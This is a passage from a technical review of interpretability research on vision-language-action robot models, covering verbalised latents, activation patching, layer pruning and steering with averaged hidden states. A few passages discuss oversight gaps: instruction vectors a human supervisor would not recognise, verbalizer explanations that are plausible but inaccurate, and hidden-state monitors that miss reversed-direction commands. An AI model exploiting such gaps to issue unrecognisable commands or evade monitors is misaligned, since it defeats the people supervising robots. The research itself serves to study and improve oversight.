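Each figure is a success rate over 100 attempts. The layer-1 strings worked almost as well as the original wording in the Object and Spatial suites. They did clearly worse in the Goal suite, where only the instruction distinguishes the ten tasks, and the layer-2 strings did about as well there as blank spaces.

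Yet Li found most of the strings unreadable, even for someone who knows the originals. In the layer-3 strings for the Spatial suite, most positions hold either "QSize", a fragment of program code, or characters from other scripts. The instruction to take the black bowl from the stove keeps "black" and "stove", and the one about the wooden cabinet keeps "black", "wooden" and "cabina". The location words are useful because the tasks in this suite differ only in where the bowl is. But the instructions for the bowl on the cookie box and the bowl next to the box both keep only "black" and "cookie". If π0 can tell those two strings apart, it must use the apparent gibberish or the positions of the words. Li reports success by suite, not by task, so it isn't clear whether π0 can distinguish them.

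There are two reasons to discount the high scores somewhat. First, each layer only adds to the token's own embedding, so much of the original instruction may still be recoverable after one layer. The decline from layer 1 to layer 3 is consistent with this explanation. Second, instructions in the Object suite need to convey very little, because the targets occupy only two positions. When Li gave π0 one instruction for all five central targets and another for the five in the corner, it still succeeded 94% of the time.

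The Spatial results are harder to dismiss, and they show that a vector can work as an instruction even when a person reading it as text would not recognise one. π0 responds to a token according to how its vector affects later layers, whereas a person relies on the token's spelling and usual meaning. Training on robot demonstrations does not push the vector's effect to match that meaning for tokens that never occur in an instruction. Li notes that this mismatch could also let someone give a robot commands that a human supervisor would not recognise.

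### Training latents that a language model can verbalise

The unreadable strings come from a model that was not trained to be readable. Designers of reasoning VLAs can train these models to be readable. Reasoning VLAs write out a plan in words before they move, which is slow. ThinkAct, with seven billion parameters, takes about 7.5 seconds per decision. To reduce this delay, *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written plan, typically some 250 tokens, with six continuous vectors, and trained a small language model, the verbalizer, to turn these vectors back into text.

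Training starts from two copies of a three-billion-parameter vision-language model. One copy, the teacher, reasons in words. It writes five plans for each example and receives a reward for each, based partly on how well the planned path matches a demonstrated one. Huang and colleagues keep the best plan, τ⁺, and the worst, τ⁻. The other copy, the student, produces the six vectors z. For the first 3,000 steps, the verbalizer learns to predict τ⁺ word by word from z, and the student learns to make that easier. Huang and colleagues then freeze the verbalizer and train the student for 1,500 more steps with a preference loss:

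L_verb = −log σ( β·[ log(p(τ⁺|z)/p_ref(τ⁺)) − log(p(τ⁻|z)/p_ref(τ⁻)) ] )

Here p(τ|z) is the probability the verbalizer assigns to a plan τ given the latents z, p_ref is the probability without z, and β is 0.1. Each logarithm measures how much z helps predict one plan. If z raises the log-probability of the good plan by 30 and that of the bad plan by 10, the bracket is 20 and the loss is about 0.13. If z helps both equally, the loss is 0.69. Dividing by p_ref matters because a language model can predict much of a plan from the plan's earlier words, and the student should not be rewarded for that part.

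Two further spatial losses pull the student's hidden state at the answer position towards the teacher's and train five extra spatial tokens, placed after z, to predict five points along the gripper's path in the image. The student's total loss is the sum of all three losses. Huang and colleagues then freeze the student and train a separate action model, which reads the keys and values of the five spatial tokens.

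The verbalizer generates text from z, while the action model receives the spatial tokens. z can affect the motion only through these tokens, which can also draw directly on the images and the instruction.

Fast-ThinkAct succeeds on 89.7% of LIBERO tasks and takes 0.8 seconds per decision, compared with 83.1% and 5.7 seconds for a ThinkAct model of the same size. Removing the verbal loss lowers its average score from 68.2% to 66.9% on three robot benchmarks, and from 52.8 to 48.5 on three benchmarks of questions about plans and scenes. The verbal loss therefore seems to help the model answer questions more than it helps it move, which is one reason to doubt that the text reveals much about how the policy chooses its motions.

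In one sample, the teacher is asked whether a room is on the ground floor, reasons at length and gets it wrong. The text decoded from the student's latents reaches the right answer, but it includes "Wait" and "Hmm" and appears to reconsider along the way. It is unclear whether the student's six latent vectors encode this hesitation, because the verbalizer learned from the teacher's prose and could have added it by itself. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions. They add that this does not affect the robot's actions, because the verbalizer serves only for interpretation. A robot can therefore act well while the accompanying text is wrong.

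X Square Robot Team (2026), in *X-Planner*, reached a similar design with a frozen reader. X-Planner plans for a separate model that produces the motion. In one mode it writes short event descriptions, such as "align the gripper above the red cup". In the other it produces a sequence of continuous states. A small trainable network, the projector, maps these into the input space of a lightweight language model, which must then reproduce the written plan r:

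L_CoT = −Σₘ log P(rₘ | z, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)

The gradients update the projector and the branch that produces the states, but not the language model. Because the language model can't adapt to the planner, the planner's states have to take a form that the language model can already process. That makes the two less likely to develop a code that only they can interpret, although the projector could still learn some of the translation. The loss has no counterpart to p_ref, so if the language model can predict "gripper" from "align the", the states need not contain that information.

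X-Planner ranked second of four models in how closely its written plans matched the reference text. On two suites of real-robot tasks, it scored 71.6 and 53.8 out of 100 for task progress, while the best baseline in each scored 59.5 and 28.5. Both robot tests used the written event descriptions, so they do not evaluate the continuous states. Even in the written mode, the motion model receives the planner's hidden states at the positions of the words, and these states may carry information that the words do not.

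### Reasoning without words

Other models reason in latent vectors instead of words. In *Latent Reasoning VLA*, Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasoning helps because it has intermediate steps, and that these steps need not be in language. Their model, LaRA-VLA, first learns to write out its reasoning, predict an encoding of the next camera image and output action tokens. During a second stage of training, latent vectors gradually replace the written words, and the word-prediction loss shrinks to zero. The image and action losses continue to shape the latents. In the last stage, an action expert learns to produce continuous motion from the latents. The model does not turn them back into text at run time.

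LaRA-VLA reaches 97.9% on LIBERO and takes 135 milliseconds per inference, well ahead of Fast-ThinkAct. But the two differ in backbone, training data and action model, so the gap doesn't show how much verbalization reduces performance. Bai and colleagues' ablation on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark for policies trained on real-robot data, is a closer test. Success was 55.2% without reasoning, 58.3% with written reasoning, 64.6% with latents in place of the text and 68.8% with latents for both text and future images. Each setup had 24 attempts at each of four tasks, so replacing text with latents added only six successes out of 96, which could be due to chance.

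Bai and colleagues have no words to inspect, so they plot the latents instead. The plot shows separate clusters for different kinds of reasoning step. This shows that the latents have not all become alike, but a person can't check the content of the reasoning from the clusters. Bai and colleagues also warn that latents without explicit supervision may still collapse as their number grows, so they restrict the model to one latent per step to reduce the risk.

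Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, propose a different check. A good thought, in their view, is one that another model can use to act better. Their model produces two continuous thoughts and compresses them into codes of 128 numbers each. During training, a second model, the verifier, decodes the same codes and tries to predict the demonstrated action from them, together with the images and the instruction. Its error enters the loss:

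L_verify = E‖v′(o, x, aₜ, t; τ′) − u‖²

Here v′ is the verifier's prediction, o the observation, x the instruction, aₜ the partly noised action at mixing level t, τ′ the thoughts as the verifier decodes them, and u the flow-matching target for that action.

The verifier's weights are a running average of the first model's weights over roughly the last 170 steps (a decay of 0.994 per step), so it is not an independent check. Thoughts written in a code that only closely related models can decode would pass. The verifier also receives the scene as input, so it may predict well while making little use of the thoughts.

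The thoughts seem to help the robot. On LIBERO-PRO, average success rose from π0.5's 26.8% to 39.3% when objects had moved, and from 24.8% to 37.1% on new tasks. The π0.5 figures are close to the averages from Chen, Hou and colleagues' corrected rerun, 27.1% and 25.6%, so the fault in the benchmark's original code is unlikely to explain the gain. Removing the verification loss lowered both scores, but removing the term that keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian distribution lowered them more. In one robot trial, the thoughts, plotted in two dimensions, barely moved when the experimenters threw irrelevant objects into view, but jumped when the green socks the robot was waiting for appeared. An operator could learn something from such a plot, but would need to know beforehand what to look for, much as with a probe.

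One compromise is to use a very small vocabulary. *Physical Words* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains one hidden state both to predict which of 16 action verbs, such as "pick" or "rotate", comes next and to match the encoding of a future camera image. The model, PhysWord, succeeds on 99.6% of LIBERO-Long tasks. The verbs are coarse, but unlike Fast-ThinkAct's sentences, they can affect the motion, because PhysWord feeds each predicted word back in before it predicts the next and the action tokens can attend to the whole sequence. Someone could therefore replace "pick" with "push" and see whether the arm moves differently.

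### Do the words describe what moves the arm?

Editing the latents can test whether a verbalizer's sentences describe information that the policy uses. Suppose a table holds two mugs and the instruction doesn't specify which to take. From the latents z, the verbalizer produces text that mentions the left mug. The experimenter changes z as little as possible until the text mentions the right mug instead, keeps the images and instruction fixed, and lets the robot act. If the arm now reaches for the right mug, the text and the motion probably depend on the same part of z. If it still reaches for the left mug, the text describes something that the policy doesn't use. As a control, random changes to z of the same size should not switch the mug in either the text or the motion.

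Neither Huang and colleagues nor the X Square team reports such an experiment, and no other VLA study appears to have done one. In Fast-ThinkAct, there is reason to expect that at least some edits would not affect the arm's movement, because the spatial tokens can take the mugs' positions directly from the image. For now, the verbalized text is evidence of what a language model can extract from z, but not of why the robot moved.

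Language-model research offers tools that can translate the hidden states of an already trained model into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a copy of a language model to take hidden states as an extra input and answer questions about them in plain language. Training takes about ten GPU-hours for a model with eight billion parameters, and an oracle trained on a base model can also interpret hidden states from fine-tuned versions of it. A VLA's backbone is a fine-tuned vision-language model, so the method seems transferable, although robot training may change a model much more than the fine-tuning in those tests did.

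Oracles have weaknesses that would probably carry over to robotics. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the hidden states and then answer from that text. In a VLA, it could recover the instruction, which Jin and colleagues found intact in OpenVLA's hidden states, and answer that the robot is about to pick up the bowl. Any vision-language model could give the same answer from the same image and instruction, so it should serve as the baseline. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the hidden state may still represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a hidden state represents from what the oracle can put into words, and finds blind spots for particular concepts.

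A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. The verbalizer describes a hidden state h in text, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from that description alone. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives the objective as maximizing cos(AR(AV(h)), h), where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with reconstruction quality as the reward. Because the reconstructor receives only text, a person can read all of its input.

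A person who reads these descriptions may still form false beliefs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether reconstruction error can be used to distinguish true descriptions from false ones. True descriptions had lower error than descriptions of other hidden states in all 320 comparisons. But when compared with fluent descriptions containing one, two or four false claims, they had lower error only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. A description can therefore identify the right hidden state even if some of its claims are false. Li's strings have the same defect more visibly, because there too a network scored the text by its effect, with no reward for literal accuracy.

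More training does not reliably fix this. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that, as training went on, explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that scores on all its tests improved early in training, but some later got worse. Both papers propose changes to the method that reduce false claims.

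No one appears to have published an application of oracles or natural language autoencoders to a VLA by early December 2026. Claims about a language model's hidden intentions are hard to verify, but if a decoded description has the robot's arm heading for the left mug, a simulator can show within seconds whether it was. The most informative tests would be moments when the robot is about to do something that the instruction and the image do not suggest, such as reaching for the spot where the mug stood in training. A method that predicted those errors would be extracting information from the hidden states that a vision-language model could not infer from the same scene.

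## What the action expert reads from the vision-language model

The action expert may not use the information that a probe or a verbalizer finds in the backbone's hidden states. To find out what it does use, researchers mainly rely on activation patching, which needs two runs of the same model, a donor and a recipient. The experimenter saves hidden states from the donor run, writes some of them over the matching states in the recipient run, and lets the rest of the network continue from there. If the recipient's motion changes, that motion depends on something in those states that differs between the two runs.

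The donor and recipient often differ in several ways at once. Suppose the donor is reaching for a banana on the right and the recipient for an apple on the left, and a patch sends the recipient's arm to the right. The patch may have transferred the object's name or the location to reach. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* separates these possibilities in three VLAs with action experts: π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2.

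### Measuring how far a patch moves the arm

The researchers set up 13 pairs of household objects in front of a real robot arm, each pair in two layouts with left and right exchanged. They combined each layout with a request for either object, which gave 52 inputs. For each donor and recipient they used the same noise, applied a patch, and converted the predicted commands into a path for the gripper. They scored the result as

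E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖²

Here τ_o is the recipient's path without the patch, and τ_patch is its path with the patch. τ_ref is the path the model predicts when asked for the other object in the recipient's own scene. E is 0 if the patch does not move the arm towards the other object, and 1 if it moves the arm all the way there.

In a simplified example, each path is reduced to its endpoint, measured in centimetres. The original reach ends at (0, 0) and a reach for the other object ends at (20, 0). If the patched reach ends at (10, 5), then E = (10·20 + 5·0)/20² = 0.5. E does not include the 5 cm at right angles, so the researchers also measured total displacement, which peaked at the same layers. An average E of 0.5 over many runs could mean either that every reach went halfway or that half the reaches switched objects completely.

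They first patched only the handoff, leaving the backbone's own computation untouched. All three experts have access to every backbone layer. In *MolmoAct2* (2026), for example, each block of the expert attends to the keys and values of the backbone layer at the same depth. Yet the experts depended mostly on a narrow band of layers:

| Model | Best single layer | Best three adjacent layers |
|---|---|---|
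| MolmoBot | over 0.50 | close to 0.70 |
| π0.5 | over 0.35 | over 0.70 |
| MolmoAct2 | nearly 0.30 | over 0.40 |

The figures are values of E. In MolmoBot, the peak is at layer 24 of 36. Neighbouring layers probably supply much the same information, which would explain why patching three layers has a larger effect than patching one. With only one layer patched, its neighbours would still pull the arm back towards the original object.

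The remaining layers also matter somewhat. When the researchers patched every layer except the strongest one or three, the arm moved towards the other object much less, but still noticeably.

### The object's name or its location

To find out what passes through this band, the researchers describe the task with three variables. V is the layout, which assigns a location to each object. S is the object named in the instruction. G = V(S) is that object's location, and so the place to reach.

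Take a recipient with the apple on the left, the banana on the right and the instruction to pick up the apple. Unpatched, it reaches left. The researchers compare three donors:

- In A, the objects have changed places and the instruction asks for the banana. The donor therefore also reaches left.
- In B, the scene is the same as the recipient's, but the instruction asks for the banana. The donor reaches right.
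- In C, the objects have changed places and the instruction still asks for the apple. The donor reaches right.

Each variable predicts a different pattern. If a patch in A transfers only the donor's S, the recipient targets the banana in its own scene and reaches right. If it transfers only V, the recipient targets the apple at its location in the donor's scene and also reaches right. If it transfers only G, the recipient still reaches left, because both runs have the same target location.

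| What the patch transfers | Reach in A | Reach in B | Reach in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout (V) | right | left | right |
| Named object (S) | right | right | left |
| Target location (G) | left | right | right |

The results of patching the handoff matched the last row. Patches in B and C produced the peaks described above, while E stayed within 0.022 of zero in A at every layer and three-layer window in all three models. Copying the handoff from a banana run into an apple run therefore made almost no difference when both objects lay in the same place. The object's name may still be decodable from these layers, but the direction of the reach does not seem to depend on it.

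This argument has a gap. These patches replaced the hidden states at every token position, so they would have transferred V and S together if both were present. The expert could then have located the donor's banana in the donor's layout and reached left, as in the G row. To rule this out, the researchers patched selected positions inside the backbone at the same depths. Patching only the image tokens, only the noun or all of the text left E within 0.05 of zero in A, compared with 0.42 to 0.88 in B and C.

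This rules out the simplest alternative, in which the image tokens hold the layout, the noun holds the name and the expert combines them. It does not quite rule out a version in which the other text positions hold both and the expert still combines them, because patching all of the text would transfer both together. Still, the simpler explanation is that the backbone combines them, and its earlier layers show how it could.

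### How the backbone arrives at a location

A patch inside the backbone also changes what the later layers compute. The researchers applied these patches at different layers and token positions so they could follow the three variables through the network. They ran 416 patches for each combination of layer, token group and comparison.

In early layers, patching the image tokens from the dominant camera brought E close to 1 in A and C, which is the pattern for V. The dominant camera is the wrist camera in π0.5 and MolmoBot, and the external camera in MolmoAct2. Patching the noun in early layers made the arm move to a different object, at that object's position in the recipient's scene, as S predicts. Both effects weakened in deeper layers.

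In middle-to-late layers, text positions took on the pattern for G. Comparison C is the clearest evidence because its donor and recipient have identical instructions, so patching the text positions can redirect the arm only if the hidden states there contain information about the scene.

In MolmoAct2, much of the information about the target location is held at tokens other than the object's name. At layer 18, patching just four tokens retained 89% of the effect of patching all the text: the noun, the full stop after the instruction, the "The" that follows it, and the "the" in "the current state of the robot". By layer 22, the effect was concentrated in a special marker at the end of the prompt and a few tokens at sentence boundaries. Representations at such positions would be hard to translate into words, since a full stop, for example, has no meaning that relates to a place on a table.

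Attention masks determine which other token positions can carry the location. In comparison B, the image tokens of MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 cannot attend to the instruction, so they are identical in both runs and patching them has no effect. π0.5's image tokens can attend to the instruction, and patching them at intermediate layers redirected the arm, so the location is also present at those positions. MolmoBot and MolmoAct2 behave alike even though one learned from simulated demonstrations and the other from real ones, which suggests that the mask matters more here than the training data.

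Shi and colleagues provide independent evidence by a cruder method, attention knockout, which prevents one group of tokens from attending to another. They blocked links at all layers of π0.5 and OpenVLA and ran 200 attempts on each LIBERO suite:

| Model and blocked link | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5: none | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| π0.5: actions to text | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
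| π0.5: actions to images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5: between images and text | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| π0.5: between images and text, and actions to text | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |
| OpenVLA: none | 75.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 58.0% |
| OpenVLA: actions to text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA: actions to images | 44.0% | 32.5% | 16.0% | 1.0% |

The Goal column is the most useful, because only the instruction distinguishes the tasks in that suite. π0.5 succeeded 96.5% of the time when its expert could not attend to any text. Information about the task must therefore have reached the expert through the image positions, and it no longer did when images and text could not exchange information in the backbone. OpenVLA, whose image patches cannot attend to the prompt, failed completely without access to the text positions but still succeeded some of the time without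 direct access to the images.

However, a success rate of 0% does not always mean that the expert lacked information it needed. Blocking the links between images and text reduced π0.5's success rate on the Long suite to 0%, but also hiding the text from the expert raised it to 71.5%. The expert had even less information in the second case, so missing information cannot explain the failure in the first. More likely, text states computed without the images were so unusual that they disrupted the expert's output. Patching has a milder form of this problem, since a state taken from one run may be inconsistent with the other states in the run it is inserted into.

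### Coordinate or choice of side?

The comparisons have only two possible targets, so a single left-or-right signal would explain the results as well as a coordinate would. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models* leaves open whether G is an explicit coordinate or a motor plan specific to that location.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fills part of this gap for MolmoBot. In simulation, the researchers moved the target to many positions on a surface, recorded the backbone's hidden states and fitted linear probes to the target's x, y and z coordinates. In houses not used for fitting, the probe for layer 21 reached an R² of 0.75, with an error in each coordinate smaller than the gripper's width. Accuracy stopped improving once the probe could use three directions in the hidden state. Moving the target by a given vector also shifted the hidden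 state in a nearly consistent direction, as one would expect if the hidden state contained a small map of the workspace.

Layer 21 comes just before layers 23 to 25, which MolmoBot's expert depends on. The backbone therefore has something close to a coordinate at about the right depth. Patching only those three directions, with targets at many positions, would show whether the expert uses it.

The same study is relevant to another limit of the patching experiments. They cover only the first moment of an attempt, when the arm is in its starting pose and both objects are visible, so they cannot show what the expert needs for a grasp. A linear classifier at layer 24 identified whether the gripper was touching the target with 91.3% accuracy. At layer 21, the hidden states encode distance to the target in two nearly separate sets of directions, one for the last 15 cm and one for longer range.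 Removing 32 long-range directions reduced the long-range probe's R² from 0.84 to almost zero but left the short-range probe's R² at 0.71. Information that could help with grasping is therefore present near the band, but decoding it does not show that the expert uses it.

### Removing the other connections

If the expert needs only a narrow band of layers, a policy should still work without the rest. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models* tested this by building versions of MolmoBot whose experts receive only one or three layers of the handoff. Some versions went through the full robot training, starting from the vision-language model. Others adapted the released policy with 50,000 further training steps. Each then made 1,000 attempts at each of three simulated tasks:

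| Layers kept | Pick | Pick and place | Place next to | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 (released policy) | 62.0% | 57.4% | 21.2% | 46.9% |
| 23–25, full training | 57.7% | 59.2% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| 24, full training | 63.0% | 53.0% | 20.8% | 45.6% |
| 23–25, adapted | 56.8% | 55.4% | 23.1% | 45.1% |
| 24, adapted | 54.7% | 54.0% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
| 12, adapted | 25.7% | 20.9% | 6.9% | 17.8% |

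Each average has a margin of error of up to 1.7 points. The version with three connections did about four points worse at picking, but made up for it on the other tasks. It also needs a third less computation. About half of the saving comes from dropping the other connections, and the rest from skipping the backbone's last ten layers, which none of the three connections use. On one graphics card, producing an action chunk took 209 milliseconds instead of 311.

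These attempts include grasping and placing, which partly addresses the objection that the patches cover only the first moment. If the expert depended on quite different layers during a grasp, the pruned policies should have failed there.

The 46.7% policy was trained with only three connections, however, and training can move information to wherever the expert can reach it. Its success shows that three connections are enough for a policy trained with them, but not that the released policy uses only those three. The adapted versions stay closer to the original, and their results clearly depend on the choice of layer, with 44.5% for layer 24 against 17.8% for layer 12. But layer 12 is far from the band, so this comparison doesn't locate the band's edges. A control at layer 20 or 28 would test them, and a fully trained layer-12 policy would show whether the backbone can learn to compute the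 location at an earlier layer.

The researchers also fine-tuned two versions of π0.5 for a real robot, one with all 18 layers and one whose action expert could attend only to layers 14 to 16. The restricted version succeeded in 67 of 100 trials and the full version in 64. With so few trials, the restricted version could plausibly be anywhere from about ten percentage points worse to sixteen points better. Results also varied by task. The restricted version placed a marker in a mug in 10 of 20 trials, compared with 15 for the full version, but put a mug in a bin in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 3.

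Pruning saves only about 5% of π0.5's computation, because the action expert reuses keys and values that the backbone has already computed. Even so, the median time for a successful attempt, averaged over the tasks, fell from 34.9 to 26.5 seconds. The researchers conjecture that the remaining layers are less prone to overfitting but have not tested this.

### Which layer to pass on

Designers who freeze the backbone have to choose layers without the help of such training. GR00T N1 uses the output of a middle layer, though NVIDIA published no layer-by-layer results to support the choice. In *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested every layer of three frozen backbones. For each layer, they trained an action head with three different random seeds and measured success on LIBERO and on CALVIN, another simulated manipulation benchmark.

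They begin with a definition of a good handoff. Let X be the input, A the demonstrated action and Z the hidden states passed to the action head. The best Z maximizes

I(Z; A) − α·I(Z; X | A)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards information about the action, while the second penalizes input information that is irrelevant to the action. α sets the size of the penalty. This trade-off is called an information bottleneck.

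Suppose the correct action depends only on whether the target is on the left or the right (one bit), and the tablecloth has one of four equally likely colours (two bits). A handoff that encodes only the side scores 1, while one that also encodes the colour scores 1 − 2α, or 0.8 if α is 0.1. By this standard, the target location G is close to an ideal handoff at the start of a reach, because it leaves out the object's name and the rest of the scene.

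The best layer varied widely:

| Backbone | Benchmark | Best layer | Success at best layer | Success at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | LIBERO | 15 of 28 | 76.3% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | LIBERO | 3 of 28 | 76.8% | 55.6% |
| ABot-Pretrain-4B | LIBERO | 31 of 36 | 98.4% | 96.6% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | CALVIN | 11 of 28 | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | CALVIN | 16 of 28 | 64.7% | 36.0% |
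| ABot-Pretrain-4B | CALVIN | 12 of 36 | 66.1% | 48.8% |

Combining several layers rarely helped. Liu and colleagues tried three methods of combining them with three ways of choosing the layers, and 47 of the 54 resulting policies did worse than the policy that used the best single layer. Five of the seven exceptions used the same method. Its advantage came from the design of its action head, since feeding that head several copies of one layer worked even better.

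The comparison somewhat favours single layers. Liu and colleagues chose the best of 28 or 36 layers using the same attempts they reported, so its score probably includes some luck. Luck could explain a gap of a few points, but some combinations scored more than 20 points below the best single layer.

Their theory only partly explains these results. Each layer is a fixed function of the one before it, so a set of layers contains as much information, relevant and irrelevant, as its shallowest member. Combining layers should therefore do no better than using the shallowest one alone, yet it did better in 28 of the 54 cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information does not measure how easily an action head can extract the relevant information.

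The same problem affects their shortcut for finding a good layer. They use the InfoNCE loss to train a small network to pick, from 512 candidate hidden states, the one that belongs to a given action chunk. They prove that an information-bottleneck objective for this matching task, with N candidates and penalty β < 1/(N − 1), has the same optimum as the objective above with α = βN/(1 − β(N − 1)). But the proof concerns ideal objectives and doesn't cover how well a particular network learns the task. In theory, information about the action can't increase with depth, but the measured matching scores rose and fell with depth, much as the success rates did. The scores therefore seem to reflect how accessible the information is.

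The shortcut works fairly well in practice and takes a ninth or less of the computation. The layer with the best matching score was on average 3.7 points worse than the best layer, while the last layer was 17.9 points worse. Always using layer 16 would have narrowed the gap slightly, to 3.3 points, but nobody could have known that in advance.

A good layer in a frozen backbone need not resemble the band in π0.5 or MolmoBot. Qwen's best layer for LIBERO is its third, which leaves the backbone few layers to combine the instruction with the scene. But the action head receives the hidden states at every token and has 16 blocks of its own to combine them. The head would then do the combining that π0.5's backbone can learn to do during robot training.

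### What a changed instruction does inside the expert

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* traces the instruction's influence beyond the vision-language model, into the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The researchers took 10,000 inputs from LIBERO-Long demonstrations and either deleted the instruction or replaced words in it with synonyms, more general terms ("fruit" for "apple"), opposite directions ("right" for "left") or the names of absent objects. Then, one layer at a time, they copied hidden states from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one and measured the change in flow-matching loss.

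GR00T N1.7 reacted most to reversed directions, mainly in the first third of its expert's 32 layers. Naming an absent object had about as little effect as using a synonym. Noun patches did redirect π0.5 from an apple to a banana, but both objects were on the table, so the new name gave the arm another target. In LIBERO-Long, the scene usually reveals the task, and a policy can continue from the image when a name matches nothing in it. A reversed direction usually points to another location in the same scene.

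The study also compared the overall arrangement of hidden states before and after each change. In GR00T N1.7, reversing directions in the instruction barely altered this arrangement but greatly changed the predicted actions. A monitor that checks only for unusual hidden states could therefore miss the kind of instruction change that matters most.

The results for π0.5 are less secure. To save computation, the researchers relied largely on attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient:

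effect ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupt)·∇M

M is the loss, and h_clean and h_corrupt are the hidden states with the original and altered instructions. At selected layers, the correlation between these estimates and the effects of real patches was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimated and real effects had opposite signs at several layers. The estimates place π0.5's sensitivity in its earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. Only the last of these regions overlaps with the band at layers 14 to 16.

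In both models, a large effect shows that the words influence the action, but not that the model interprets them correctly. The loss compares every prediction with the original demonstration, so a prediction that correctly follows "right" instead of "left" scores as badly as one that follows neither. The experiments also measure only predicted actions, not rollouts. Full rollouts with injected states are a harder test, and they show that a copied motion can remain strongly tied to the donor's coordinates.

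### When the controller has its own cameras

A dual-system controller receives camera images directly, so it may not need the target's location from the backbone. Cui and colleagues tested what their single latent vector contributes in early versions of OpenHelix. They used the CALVIN benchmark, in which the robot attempts up to five tasks in a row and the score is the average number completed before the first failure.

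The first experiment varied how often the latent was refreshed. Refreshing it at every step or only once in 60 steps, the maximum length of an attempt, made little difference to performance, even when the objects moved during the attempt. If the latent carried the target's location, it should have become misleading as soon as the target moved, unless the controller ignored that part of it.

Cui and colleagues then compared the latent with word vectors while a blue block slid to the left. The nearest words named the target object, spatial relations and the action in the instruction, along with some noise. The latent stayed closer to "right" than to "left" throughout, whichever way the arm moved, and its similarity to spatial words hardly changed over time. They conclude that the backbone mostly passes on the meaning of the instruction. A comparison with words could miss a location encoded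 differently, but the delay test also supports their conclusion.

Another test seems to contradict this, because removing the images from the backbone reduced the score from 3.45 to 1.77 in 100 test sequences. Cui and colleagues take this to mean that the backbone contributes more than language. But in the full test of 1,000 sequences, the controller scored 3.27 with no backbone at all, using only its original text encoder. Since a representation of the instruction alone can support a score well above 1.77, the image-free backbone may have scored low because it produced a poor latent.

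Also training the latent to predict the arm's motion raised the 100-sequence score to 4.01. In the full test, this version scored 3.45 with a delay of 10 steps and 3.44 when the backbone ran only once, so what the extra training added did not depend on frequent updates. The backbone helped more when the instructions had richer wording, raising the score from 1.42 for the controller alone to 2.26.

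Figure's Helix has the same general layout, but the OpenHelix results may not apply to it. Helix trains its backbone and controller together, while OpenHelix freezes the backbone and trains only a token and a projection on the backbone side. Figure describes the vector passed to the controller as containing all the task-relevant meaning the backbone extracts. In January 2026, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* again described a controller that receives "semantic" latents, now for walking as well as handling objects.

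Neither page reports a probe, an activation-patching experiment or a delay test that would support the word "semantic". Cui and colleagues' survey lists what each dual-system model passes to its controller, but has no information for Helix. As of early December 2026, no one outside Figure appears to have published an analysis of Helix's latent vector. Figure could run the simplest test by freezing the vector halfway through a reach, moving the target and recording whether the hand follows it.

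## Inserting one task's hidden states into another

A patch at the first step changes only one prediction. If experimenters apply an edit throughout a rollout, they can see whether the robot completes a different task from the one in its instruction, and where the arm goes when the objects have moved.

### Adding a task back

The averaged hidden states that Li unembedded into unreadable instructions also work as edits. Li calls them text latents. For one task, the text latent is

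T = (1/N)·Σₖ Σᵢ h(k, i)

where h(k, i) stands for π0's hidden states at the instruction's tokens at time step i of demonstration k, and N is the total number of time steps in the 20 demonstrations. An experimenter can add T directly to the hidden states of a new run.

To test whether T contains the task, Li replaced the instruction with blank spaces and added T at every step. Success rose from 28% to 94% in LIBERO's Object suite, from 16% to 82% in the Goal suite and from 23% to 81% in the Spatial suite. The Goal result is the strongest evidence that T contains the task, because in that suite only T specified which task π0 should do.

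### Blending two tasks

π0 can put the cream cheese in the bowl, and it can put the bowl on top of the cabinet, but it usually fails to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. Li built a benchmark of 20 such tasks, called libero-ood. Each one combines a grasp and a placement that π0 learned in separate tasks, and no demonstration shows the path between them.

Li steered π0 through these tasks with two text latents, T₁ for the task that supplies the grasp and T₂ for the task that supplies the placement. The written instruction still named the new task. At step i, the edit was

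h ← h + [(1 − α)T₁ + αT₂] − [(1 − α)T₂ + αT₁]

with α = i/λ, capped at 1, where λ is the average length of a LIBERO attempt. Collecting terms makes the rule simpler. T₁ appears with the coefficient (1 − α) − α = 1 − 2α, and T₂ with α − (1 − α) = −(1 − 2α), so

h ← h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

| α | Amount added to h |
|---|---|
| 0 | T₁ − T₂ |
| 0.25 | 0.5·(T₁ − T₂) |
| 0.5 | nothing |
| 1 | T₂ − T₁ |

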